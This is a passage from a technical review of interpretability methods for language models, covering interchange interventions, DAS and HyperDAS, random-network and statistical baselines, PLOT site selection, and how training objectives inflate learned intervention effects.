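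A stricter split did help on the Mary and John task. In the main experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the two sets, they could no longer align the algorithm with the random 410M model, even with a complex map. The trained model still reached perfect IIA with a non-linear map and fairly high IIA with a linear one. The map for the random model had apparently relied on particular names. This is good evidence for splitting by entity, as RAVEL does, though it comes from one task and one model size, and testing on new objects was not enough on the equality task.

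A search may also fail because training stopped too early. In the researchers' runs on the random 31M model, the loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. Anyone who had stopped at step 5,000 would have concluded that the random model could not be aligned, and would have trusted a high score on the trained model too much.

### The case for staying linear

One response is to keep the map linear and treat linearity as a hypothesis about networks that could be false. A linear map can rotate activations, but it cannot compute whether two vectors are equal, so it is less able to solve the task by itself. Later layers also begin by multiplying activations by matrices, so they can easily use information along a direction. The Pythia results fit this view, since the linear scores followed the model's performance while the most flexible map scored near 100% throughout.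 Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may learn some of the task too.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend the method without making linearity part of its definition. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system implements almost any computation if implementation is defined loosely enough. They accept that if every map is allowed, every network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm for its task. But they deny that all of these matches are good explanations.

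In their view, an explanation should predict what a system will do in new cases. Their example is a child who sees two shapes and two faces and judges whether both pairs match or both differ. If the child compares the shapes, compares the faces and then compares the two results, they should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided they can tell up from down. A lookup table wouldn't let us predict this, because it has no entries for arrows. A map is better evidence when it uses the system's own way of representing things, because new inputs will then be represented in the same way. Which maps do this may vary with the system and the task.

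This seems right about explanation, but it requires a harder test than most studies run. New vectors from the same distribution did not reveal the problem with the map on the random equality network. The arrows correspond to a variant of the task that was not used to train the map. Geiger and colleagues also describe the theorem's maps as too complex for reversible networks to learn. That is true for the algorithm that copies the first vector, but the RevNets did learn maps for the Mary and John algorithm on random models.

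They add that even a contrived map gives perfect control in principle, because the experimenter can set each of the algorithm's variables and get the predicted result. In practice, someone has to supply the right answers to train the map, and the control works only where the map generalises. The map for the random Pythia model would be useless to an operator who needed it to work on a new name.

A linear map cannot find a variable that the network stores non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction stores which symbol occurred, and its magnitude stores the position. When a symbol occurs twice, both positions lie on the same line, so no linear subspace separates them. Other apparent cases are less clear. Researchers reported that a model trained on the board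 game Othello represented the board non-linearly, but later work disputed this. Language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, which a two-dimensional linear subspace can hold.

Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, so as far as is known, restricting the map to be linear loses little in language models. The evidence is rather weak, though, because most searches for causal variables in these models have used only linear maps and would have missed variables stored non-linearly.

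### How to test a particular map

The simplest check is to repeat the whole search on a network with the same architecture but random weights. This shows how much a trained map can achieve when the network has no learned structure to find, whereas replacing the learned rotation with a random one shows what an untrained map scores. On the Mary and John task, the check shows that a perfect score with a RevNet is not evidence of learned structure unless the test uses new names. The map needs to be trained for as long on the random network as on the real one, because the loss can drop late in training.

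Control tasks keep the trained network but replace the variable with an arbitrary one. Hewitt and Liang devised them for probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from activations, and Arora and colleagues later applied them to interventions. For the Mary and John task, an experimenter could toss a coin for each pair of names and train the map so that a swap changes the answer whenever the two tosses differ. The network never learned these tosses, so any success comes from the map's capacity to memorise. A score of 95% on the real variable is impressive if the map scores 55% on the arbitrary one, but not if it scores 90%. The lookup table from the proof would score 100% on both. Because each toss is assigned to a pair of names, this control would probably catch a map that depends on particular names, but it might miss one that has learned the task's general rule.

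A third option is to train maps of increasing flexibility and plot IIA against the number of layers or the width. For the 410M model, the curve shifted during training as progressively simpler maps became sufficient. Comparing the curves for a trained and a random network is therefore more informative than comparing single scores at the flexible end, where both are close to 100%. But the curve does not show how much flexibility to allow. Researchers working on probes faced the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity and, as Sutter and colleagues note, never agreed on a solution.

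*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "active" regions, because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. For interpretability, the paper proposes running the full method on $B$ randomised networks and counting how many score at least as well as the real one:

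$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks with } T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}$$

Here $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the real network and $T_b$ is the score on randomised network $b$. A small $\hat{p}$ means that random networks rarely do as well. With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible $\hat{p}$ is about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If a trained Pythia model and 100 random ones all reached an IIA of 100%, $\hat{p}$ would be 101/101, or 1, and the trained model's score would be no evidence of learned structure.

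The paper's experiments used probes instead of swaps. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but the test did not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers. The results for geography were more favourable. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M. The comparison networks kept the trained word embeddings but had random weights in the layers above them. The embeddings of place names already carried much of the information, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of about 0.45. The random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end, while the trained model's final layers did significantly better than that.

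Randomising the whole network tests whether training contributed anything at all, while randomising everything except the embeddings tests whether the later layers added anything to them. Some versions take little compute, such as rotating the activations at random or resetting one block of layers. For learned interventions, most of the compute goes into training a new map for every randomised network, which may be why published IIA scores usually come without such a test.

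### Finding the inputs on which a hypothesis holds

These checks mostly concern suspiciously high scores. For middling scores, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose looking at which pairs of inputs fail. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly and draw a graph with each input as a point. A line joins two inputs if swaps between them give the predicted answer in both directions. The hypothesis holds completely within any group whose members are all joined to one another. Finding such groups takes a lot of computation, and one failed swap can break them, so the researchers accept groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are joined. They then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

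They demonstrated this on GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to compute $(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$, where each $o$ is a true-or-false comparison between tokens. DAS found a site in layer 7 where swapping the supposed final answer had an IIA of about 0.78. The graph split the inputs into two groups by whether $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was true. Swaps mostly worked between inputs in the same group but often failed between inputs in different groups.

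A site that carries only $o_3$ would produce this pattern. When $o_1 \wedge o_2$ is false for both inputs, the answer is $o_3$, so copying $o_3$ copies the answer. When it is true for both, the answer is "true" regardless of the swap. When it is true for only one input, the swap gives the predicted answer only if the source's $o_3$ is true, which is half the time. If the three comparisons are independent and each is true half the time, two random inputs have the same value of $o_1 \wedge o_2$ with probability 5/8. The expected IIA is then 5/8 + 3/8 × 1/2, or about 0.81, close to the observed 0.78. So the site probably stored a different variable that often agrees with the final answer, rather than storing the final answer unreliably.

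Li and colleagues then added $o_1 \wedge o_2$ to the hypothesis as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which identified $o_1$ as the next missing part. The method can help improve a hypothesis, but it can't detect an overly flexible map. If every swap succeeds, the graph joins every pair of inputs and contains no information.

### When several algorithms fit one network

Even when a map passes these tests, more than one explanation may fit the network. Méloux and colleagues searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, including in random networks. Several algorithms could fit one network, and a single algorithm could also fit several of its subspaces. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning the available observations do not determine a unique answer.

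*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the minimal example of a network that copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, into two units, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Setting $B$ to 0 leaves the output equal to $X$, so $A$ alone seems to explain the behaviour, but by the same test, so does $B$ alone. Preferring the smallest explanation does not help to choose between them, because each uses one unit and the two units have identical roles in the network.

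Setting $A$ to 1 when the input is 0 does settle it. The output becomes 1, which the explanation that includes only $B$ cannot predict, so only the explanation with both units remains. An interchange intervention performs this test, because 1 is the value $A$ takes on the other input. This is an advantage of swaps over removing components. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which swaps will separate the candidates, and a high IIA for one hypothesis does not rule out a high IIA for a rival. Restricting the map reduces the number of rivals, and testing more kinds of swap eliminates some of the rest.

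Two DAS searches can return different directions that define the same intervention. Rotating the learned directions within their subspace replaces $R$ with $QR$, where $Q$ is a rotation. Since $(QR)^{\top}QR = R^{\top}R$, every swap stays the same.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, consider representations in which each concept depends on its own block of coordinates, and ask which changes of coordinates preserve every causal account built on those blocks. Any invertible change within each block, linear or not, followed by a reordering of coordinates, preserves them all, as long as the record of which coordinates belong to which concept changes to match. Any other transformation breaks at least one such account, though it may leave a particular one intact.

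A map that mixes two blocks can make a concept harder to control, even if the map is invertible. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be concepts with values 0 or 1, and replace them with $y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $y_2 = x_2$, where $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two inputs differ. This change is invertible, but setting $x_1$ to 0 now requires copying the current value of $y_2$ into $y_1$, so the operator can no longer set $x_1$ by writing a fixed value into one block. Reading $x_1$ also requires both $y_1$ and $y_2$.

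An intervention should therefore change a whole block, because two equally good searches may divide the same block into different coordinates. In a small synthetic experiment, Zaghw and colleagues transferred block edits between separately trained models, and the edits approximately kept their intended effects. The theorem assumes blocks that already correspond to concepts, so it cannot show whether those blocks were already in the network or a flexible map created them.

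## Where in the network the intervention may act

Even with a linear map, the experimenter has to decide where to apply it. Llama3-8B has 32 layers, so a prompt of 20 tokens has 640 possible sites, and DAS needs a separate training run for each one. Researchers usually avoid most of this search by always intervening on the last token of the entity's name, although Sun and colleagues note that this isn't the right place for every entity. Their method, HyperDAS, learns which tokens to intervene on. This adds another way for training to raise the score without finding anything the network uses, so they restricted the method in several ways.

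### How HyperDAS chooses tokens and directions

HyperDAS trains a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output sets the parameters of another computation, in this case a swap. The experimenter fixes the layer. The hypernetwork is an eight-block transformer that takes a description such as "the country of a city" and the target model's activations on both prompts, and condenses them into one vector $e$.

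HyperDAS uses $e$ to choose tokens. For each base token $b$ it computes weights that sum to 1, with one weight $G_{b,c}$ for each source token $c$ and one weight $G_{b,\text{self}}$ for leaving $b$ alone. During training, the swap at $b$ takes its source coordinates from a blend:

$$\tilde h_b = G_{b,\text{self}}\,h_b + \sum_c G_{b,c}\,h_c$$

The weights are soft because gradient descent cannot gradually adjust a yes-or-no choice. In the Vienna example, the trained hypernetwork pairs "Paris" with "nna" and leaves the other base tokens alone.

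HyperDAS also uses $e$ to build the subspace. It keeps one learned matrix $R'$ with 128 perpendicular unit rows, computes a vector $v$ from $e$, and reflects the rows:

$$R = R'\left(I - \frac{2vv^{\top}}{v^{\top}v}\right)$$

This operation, a Householder reflection, reverses the component along $v$ and leaves every direction perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. It preserves lengths and angles, so the rows of $R$ are still perpendicular unit vectors, and HyperDAS can use $R$ in an ordinary interchange intervention.

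A single reflection leaves at least 127 of a subspace's 128 dimensions unchanged, so the subspaces for any two concepts share at least 126. Sun and colleagues found that the vectors $v$ cluster by attribute, and suggest that this explains how HyperDAS separates a city's country from its latitude. If so, one or two directions account for most of the separation. But $v$ can also change with each pair of prompts, and this seems to matter. Removing the attention that lets $e$ depend on the two runs lowered Cause for cities only from 70.8% to 68.2%, but lowered Isolate from 93.9% to 83.9%.

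### The shortcuts and the restrictions that block them

If a hypernetwork can read the question in the base prompt, it can score well on Isolate without separating the two attributes. Suppose the base prompt is "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the country of" and the description specifies latitude. The model should still answer "Austria". A hypernetwork that can read the word "country" can learn to do nothing whenever the question and the description name different attributes. Sun and colleagues therefore hide every base token from the attribute's name onwards, so HyperDAS can neither read nor write to those tokens.

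The soft weights allow another shortcut, copying one source token into most of the base prompt. To discourage this, the researchers add up the weight that each source token gives to all base tokens and penalise any total above 1. They phase the penalty in during the second half of training.

But too much of this penalty leads the swap to mix many activations, which the researchers consider closer to steering or editing than to interpretation. Suppose both prompts have ten tokens. Copying one source token into all ten base tokens gives that source token a total weight of 10, which is penalized. If every base token instead spreads its weight evenly over the ten source tokens and the option of no change, each source token's total is 10/11, and the penalty is zero.

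With soft weights, HyperDAS reached a Disentangle score of about 94% whether it was trained with no penalty, a moderate one or an excessive one. At test time, however, it keeps a pair of tokens only if the pair's weight is the highest in both its row and its column of the weight matrix. It sets that weight to 1 and leaves all other base tokens unchanged. Under this rule, the version without a penalty performed poorly and the one with the excessive penalty failed completely, despite their similar soft scores.

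The subspace restriction limits what a swap can write. With one-to-one pairs, the optimiser can select which 128 directions to copy from a real source token, but it cannot create new values. The restriction also improves performance. When HyperDAS copied whole activations instead, its Cause score fell to 0.8% and its Isolate score rose to 97.4%, which suggests that it had learned to leave the answer unchanged.

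The last restriction, symmetry, is optional. If a concept has a location, the intervention should read it from the source and write it to the base at the same kind of token. The method enforces this by randomly switching the order in which the token-scoring function receives the base and source activations, so that the function cannot learn different rules for the two.

### What the restrictions cost on RAVEL

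Sun and colleagues compared both versions with multi-task DAS, the earlier method that also trains for isolation but always intervenes on the last token of the entity's name. Each cell gives the Cause score and then the Isolate score, in percent, for Llama3-8B at the best layer between 10 and 15.

| Entity type | Multi-task DAS | Symmetric HyperDAS | Asymmetric HyperDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 55.8 / 77.9 | 76.9 / 90.9 | 70.8 / 93.9 |
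| Nobel laureates | 56.0 / 93.5 | 59.2 / 88.4 | 55.4 / 95.1 |
| Occupations | 50.7 / 88.1 | 47.1 / 89.1 | 50.4 / 99.1 |
| Physical objects | 85.0 / 97.9 | 94.8 / 97.5 | 92.7 / 97.2 |
| Verbs | 74.3 / 79.6 | 42.3 / 82.9 | 93.0 / 98.9 |
| Average Disentangle | 76.0 | 76.9 | 84.7 |

The symmetric version averages nearly eight points lower than the asymmetric one, and most of that gap comes from verbs. Without verbs, the averages are 75.6 for multi-task DAS, 80.5 for the symmetric version and 81.8 for the asymmetric one. For cities and physical objects, the symmetric version did slightly better overall than the asymmetric one.

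These figures come from a separate HyperDAS model for each entity type. A single asymmetric model for all five types scored 80.7, and its symmetric counterpart scored the 54.8 mentioned earlier. The separate symmetric models worked much better, so the 54.8 probably reflects a failure of training more than the absence of a symmetric solution.

Better token choice doesn't explain all of HyperDAS's gain over multi-task DAS. For city names of three tokens, the symmetric version mostly chose the last token in both prompts, which is the token multi-task DAS uses, yet its Cause score for cities was 21 points higher. Some of the improvement may come from HyperDAS's greater freedom to swap several tokens at once, which its best model did in 53% of cases, or to adapt the subspace to each pair of prompts. HyperDAS also needs about 2.4 times as much computation per training epoch as multi-task DAS on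 the researchers' test task.

### Discoveries or exploits?

Two patterns in where HyperDAS intervenes look suspicious. In three-token city names, the asymmetric version read from the last token in at least 95% of source prompts but usually wrote to the second-to-last token in the base prompt. It also read from the entity's name at all three layers that the researchers examined closely, but where it wrote varied by layer. At layer 7 it often wrote to seemingly random tokens or the marker at the start of the text, at layer 15 it wrote to the entity, and at layer 29 it often wrote to formatting tokens in prompts written as JSON, a data format full of braces and quotation marks.

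Writing to a different token is not necessarily an exploit. Later tokens can draw on every token in a name, so a value written to the second-to-last one may reach the answer by a normal route. But a high score is then weak evidence that the model stores the attribute there.

In some JSON prompts, the order of the tokens shows whether a token could store the attribute. One RAVEL prompt begins with an opening brace, then the label "city", the name "Nagoya" and the label "language". Llama passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the brace has the same activation whichever city follows and cannot store Nagoya's language. If a swap at the brace changes the answer, it does so by writing information to a position that did not hold the attribute. A comma or quotation mark after the name could store the language.

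The mask may have pushed HyperDAS towards these tokens. By layer 29, much of the information the model needs has probably moved to the end of the prompt, where the mask prevents HyperDAS from writing. In the Nagoya prompt, HyperDAS can write only to the formatting, the first label and the name.

*LLM-Microscope* (2025) provides independent evidence that punctuation can carry information about the preceding text. It reports that this text is easiest to reconstruct from the activations of determiners, prepositions and punctuation marks, and hardest from those of nouns and adjectives. But this does not prove that the model uses the information.

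In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether models use the activations at punctuation tokens. They fine-tuned three models to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules, then set activations to zero at one layer at a time. Punctuation is necessary at a layer if zeroing its activations ruins accuracy, and sufficient if the model stays accurate when all other activations are zeroed. Periods and question marks were both necessary and sufficient in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, 1 of 24 in a DeepSeek model and none in Gemma.

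With zeroing, though, keeping more of the prompt could make the model worse. At layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy was high when only the question mark was kept but low when only the periods were zeroed. Copying the whole activation of the first period from another prompt avoids this problem, and it produced a similar ranking of models. The swap worked best at layer 4 in GPT-2, its accuracy rose from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4 in DeepSeek, and it had almost no effect in Gemma. Results about punctuation in one model therefore don't reliably carry over to another, and the layer-29 choices need to be tested separately in Llama3-8B.

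That test could copy the whole activation at the comma after one city's name to the comma after another city's name. If the answer follows the source city, the comma carries the attribute. The experimenter should also keep some entities out of training. HyperDAS is trained and tested on different prompts but apparently the same entities, since both sets contain 928 Nobel laureates and 563 physical objects. A hypernetwork that reads the source run could learn something specific to each name, which is how a flexible map succeeded on a random network in the Mary and John task.

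### Narrowing the sites before training

Choosing a site takes less computation if the experimenter first compares the effects of simple swaps. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) gives each hypothesised variable and each candidate site a signature. The variable's signature records how the hypothesis's answers change over a set of base and source pairs when the variable changes. The site's signature records how the network's outputs change when the experimenter swaps the activation there. A good site for a variable should have a signature similar to the variable's.

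PLOT matches the two collections using optimal transport, a method that moves a quantity from one collection to the other while minimizing the total squared distance between signatures, weighted by the amount moved. It tests the best-matched layers on separate pairs and keeps the best one. The experimenter can then train DAS in that layer, or repeat the matching with smaller parts of the layer without training a subspace.

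The test used Gemma-2-2B and questions such as "A banana is yellow. What color is a banana?", followed by four lettered options. The two variables were the position of the correct option and its letter. The search covered 26 layers, always at the last token. With ten subspace sizes for each variable at each layer, full DAS trains 520 subspaces, while DAS after PLOT trains 20.

| Method | IIA | Running time (minutes) |
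|---|---|---|
| DAS at every layer | 89.6% | 510 |
| PLOT, then DAS | 87.5% | 25 |
| PLOT with principal components, no DAS | 86.1% | 68 |
| Learned mask over principal components | 85.7% | 15 |

PLOT followed by DAS lost about two points and ran 20 times faster. All of the loss was in the position variable, where IIA fell from 92.2% to 88.1%. The competing method in the last row, which learns which principal components to swap, was faster still and nearly as accurate, so these results support PLOT more as a way to speed up DAS than as a method that beats every alternative. On a tiny network that adds four-bit numbers, DAS reached 99.1% with or without PLOT, but PLOT cut the time from 54.7 seconds to 15.2.

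Matching with ordinary optimal transport gives every layer an equal share, even when most layers are irrelevant. In all five runs it chose layer 6 for the position variable, where swapping the whole activation had an accuracy of 0%. A version that can leave layers unmatched chose layer 17 or 19, with accuracies between 68.5% and 77.5%. However, transport may not be essential. In a variant without DAS, ranking sites directly by IIA reached 85.3%, compared with 83.3% for the default matching and 86.2% for transport with a different signature.

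PLOT's first stage swaps whole activations, so it tends to exclude sites where only a learned direction has an effect. This protects against some exploits, but it could miss a layer where swapping the whole activation changes several variables at once and hides the one of interest. The language-model scores also provide little evidence about scope, since the target variable should change in every test pair. In the addition task, Chang and colleagues gave equal weight to pairs in which the target variable should change and pairs in which it should stay the same.

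Some researchers still test every candidate site. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) trains DAS at every layer and template position and, when combining results, reports the highest score across layers. The highest of many scores is partly due to luck, so the experimenter should choose the site using one set of pairs and report its score on another.

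### Later methods

Later learned interventions have kept some of HyperDAS's restrictions and dropped others. Muratore and Mathis use a linear subspace of fixed size at a site the experimenter chooses, and they keep each edit to roughly the size that ordinary swaps produce there. Training the subspace for control as well as for swaps lowered its IIA by 1.9 points and raised the share of successful requests by 7.9 points.

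*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with HyperDAS, drops token selection. Its simplified hypernetwork turns a written instruction into a steering vector, which is applied at every token position in one layer. On Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.934 out of 2 for instructions it had not seen in training, compared with 1.091 for putting the instruction in the prompt. The score combines following the instruction, answering the original prompt and writing fluently, so it would miss many side effects. The paper suggests that choosing positions more carefully could reduce unintended effects.

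A limit on the number of neurons can replace a limit on location. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) change up to 64 neurons in the outputs of attention heads, fewer than 0.1% of the total, in any layer. Across 12 tasks and three models, this usually made the model perform the task without examples and worked better than steering vectors that change every dimension. With so few neurons, spreading them over several layers worked clearly better than confining them to one. The neurons also interact, and some of the 16 that a first estimate ranked highest on an English-to-French task made the right answer less likely, so the method repeatedly revises which neurons it changes and how strongly.

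*GAPS* (2026) restricts steering by input as well as by location. It adds gates for individual dimensions to methods that already turn steering on or off for each token. In Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B, the methods with these gates reduced toxic text as much as those without them, with equal or less damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text, at both layers tested (15 and 18).

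## What the training objective should reward

Once the map and the site are fixed, the direction a search finds depends on its loss. DAS normally uses cross-entropy, which falls as the altered network gives more probability to the predicted answer. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, scores each method by how far its swaps move the log odds between two possible next words. DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation. This is puzzling because the entire activation contains the part DAS selects.

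Tanyel and Ayvaz show that intervening on part of a representation can have a larger effect than intervening on all of it, without isolating the variable more cleanly. They also show that most of the excess comes from the training loss, so a larger effect does not establish that DAS has separated the variable from noise.

### Why a part can exceed the whole

Let $\Delta$ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output, meaning how strongly the output responds to movement in each direction. The output here is the logit difference, the score of the source's answer minus the score of the base's. For small changes, adding a vector $u$ to the activation changes the output by $w\cdot u$. Whole-state patching adds $\Delta$, so its effect is $w\cdot\Delta$. A swap along a unit direction $d$ adds only $(d\cdot\Delta)\,d$, so its effect is

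$$e(d) = (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$$

If $d_1, d_2, \dots$ are perpendicular directions that together span the whole space, the pieces they add sum to $\Delta$, and so

$$\sum_j e(d_j) = w\cdot\Delta$$

Because the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the others is in the opposite direction.

Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example in two dimensions. The inputs change the activation by $\Delta = (1, 0)$, and the output responds equally to both coordinates, so $w = (1, 1)$. Whole-state patching changes the output by 1, and so does a swap along (1, 0), the direction in which the activation changes. The best direction lies halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$, at 22.5 degrees to each. A swap along it adds (0.854, 0.354) to the base activation and changes the output by 1.207. A swap along the perpendicular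 direction adds (0.146, −0.354) and changes the output by −0.207.

The extra 0.207 comes from moving the second coordinate, which has the same value for both inputs. The perpendicular direction has a negative effect only because it moves that coordinate back, so the search had no competing signal to remove. If $w$ is (0, 1) instead, whole-state patching has no effect, but the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this dormant path.

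The size of the possible excess depends on the angle $\theta$ between $\Delta$ and $w$. For a direction at angle $\varphi$ from $\Delta$ towards $w$, the effect is proportional to $\cos\varphi\cos(\theta-\varphi)$, which is largest at $\varphi = \theta/2$. Dividing that maximum by the effect of the whole gives

$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

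At 45 degrees the ratio is 1.207, as in the example. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees just before the output of real language models, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. At that angle, most of the change in the activation is perpendicular to the direction the output depends on, so a search can find an effect much larger than that of the whole change.

The formula assumes that all pairs of inputs share nearly the same $w$, which is true when every pair contrasts the same two words. When the answers vary, one direction may not be enough. In a version of the Mary and John task with twenty names, no single direction the researchers found matched the whole activation in any model, but subspaces of 16 or more dimensions exceeded it in every model.

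### Seeking an effect or aiming at one

Cross-entropy reaches zero only when the altered network gives the predicted answer a probability of 100%. Suppose the network gives its answer to the source input a probability of 80%. A swap that reproduces this output has a loss of $-\ln 0.8$, or 0.22. A swap that raises the probability to 95% has a loss of 0.05, so minimizing the loss favors the second swap, even though it makes the network more confident than it was on the source input.

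Tanyel and Ayvaz call such objectives effect-seeking. A target-aimed objective is lowest when the intervention has a chosen effect, so it penalises overshooting. One example is the squared difference between the swap's effect and the effect of replacing the whole input. Some methods don't use the effect at all, such as taking the difference between the mean activations of two classes.

They compared these objectives on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They started at the readout, the last layer's output at the last token. Only a normalisation and the conversion to word scores follow it, so copying the source's whole state there reproduces the source's output exactly. The resulting change in the logit difference is the total effect of the input, $T$. For each task and model, they trained one direction with each loss from the same three random starting points,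 then measured its effect on held-out pairs.

In 1,124 of the 1,168 combinations of task and model, some direction could produce an effect larger than $T$. Training with cross-entropy exceeded $T$ in 1,096 of those, with a median effect between 1.64 and 3.00 times $T$ depending on the model. Training with a squared error aimed at $T$ missed it by a median of 3%. Only the loss differed between the two, so it must account for the gap.

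The researchers also tested other explanations. Training for ten times as long left the cross-entropy results much the same. A second feature that opposes the first could lower their combined effect, so the researchers rebuilt six grammar tasks to change only whether the subject was singular or plural. The excess remained in all 84 combinations. It also persisted on new templates for the two-name Mary and John task in all thirteen models tested. But on sentences with a different grammatical construction from the training data, even the strongest direction found in training exceeded $T$ in only 97 of 210 cases.

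The exceptions also fit this account. In 27 of the 28 cases where cross-entropy could have exceeded $T$ but did not, the model gave the base's answer, a word such as "ever", a probability below 1%. Making an improbable word even less probable barely changes cross-entropy, though it can raise the logit difference a lot.

Aiming at $T$ lowered the share of swaps after which the source's answer beat the base's. That share was 86 to 94% for the squared-error directions, compared with 96 to 100% for the cross-entropy directions and 93 to 97% for whole-state patching (medians by model).

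A correct effect size also doesn't identify the right direction. In the two-dimensional example, swaps along (1, 0) and along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ both have an effect of exactly 1. The activation changes along the first direction, while the output responds to the second. An objective that targets an effect of 1 scores them equally.

### Excess effects inside the network

At most earlier sites, copying the whole activation does not give $T$, because the output also depends on other token positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore measured the effect of copying the whole activation at each site and used that as the reference. They covered 78 tasks in six models with up to a billion parameters, testing every second layer. DAS trained with cross-entropy significantly exceeded this reference at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change of input reached. The median excess at those sites was 0.14 $T$.

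One example uses the film review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The source review uses negative words, so swapping in its activation should change the answer from "great" to "terrible". At the word "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole activation moved the output by 0.09 $T$, while copying only the direction DAS learned moved it by 0.86 $T$.

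Much of this difference came from attention. How much a later token attends to "cherished" depends on the activation there. An attention weight of 1% becomes large only if its attention score rises by about $\ln 100$, or 4.6. Copying the source activation may barely change that score, but a learned direction can mix the change between the inputs with a component that raises the score. To test this, the researchers held all later attention weights at their values in the base run. This reduced the learned effect at "cherished" to 0.09 $T$. Over all sites, it removed 58% of the summed excess but kept 90% of the summed effect of whole-state patching.

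The training target also has to suit the site. Most sites contribute only part of $T$, so interventions trained with a squared error toward $T$ exceeded the whole-state effect by a median of 0.09 $T$ inside the network, close to the 0.11 $T$ for cross-entropy. Interventions trained with the same loss toward each site's own whole-state effect stayed near that effect.

### The route test and what to report

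Their route test measures how much of a learned effect the network itself produces at a site:

1. On the training pairs, copy the whole activation at the site, alone and together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer. Find the combination in which the site adds most.
2. On held-out pairs, measure what the site adds in that combination. This is the whole-state reference.
3. Measure the learned direction's effect on the same held-out pairs, once normally and once with later attention held at its base values.
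4. Resample the pairs to get 95% intervals for both effects, their difference and their ratio.

Allowing a second part of the sentence gives the network a fairer chance, because a site may have an effect only in combination with another. At the readout the reference is exactly $T$, so the first two steps are unnecessary. Tanyel and Ayvaz then recommend a three-step check for anyone who reports a learned effect:

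1. Give the whole-state reference with its interval.
2. If it is above zero, give the ratio of the learned effect to it. Attribute any excess to the training objective, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the reference is not above zero but the learned effect is, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site. If the difference is also above zero, the site is "off-route".

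In every case, the experimenter should also report how much of the effect disappears when attention is held fixed. The table shows this check for the film review and, in the last row, for a sentence about a doctor. Effects are given as multiples of $T$.

| Site | Learned effect | Whole-state reference | Ratio | Removed by holding attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
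| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | – | 88% |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | – | 12% |

The last two sites are off-route. The researchers found 4,300 such sites, most with small effects (median 0.04 $T$). The ratio of 0.62 at "sweet" is not evidence against DAS, because a single direction at one site may miss effects the site has in combination with another word.

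The check needs at most five altered runs per held-out pair and no gradients, but choosing the combination takes further runs on the training pairs. The researchers' OwnEffect library computes these quantities for a direction or subspace produced by any method, in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma-2 models.

### CausalGym's ranking, re-examined

Tanyel and Ayvaz used the same reference to reconsider why DAS leads *CausalGym*. They rebuilt the benchmark's results in six models and, in each layer, identified the part of the sentence where DAS did best. Whole-state patching had about the same effect there as at its own best site. Almost all of DAS's lead was therefore excess, not the result of finding better places to intervene.

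The benchmark's own control had given a similar result. The control task replaces the two answers with arbitrary words, "dog" and "give", and the benchmark subtracts the score on it from the score on the real task. By that measure, DAS did better than whole-state patching on the median task in only the two smallest of nine models.

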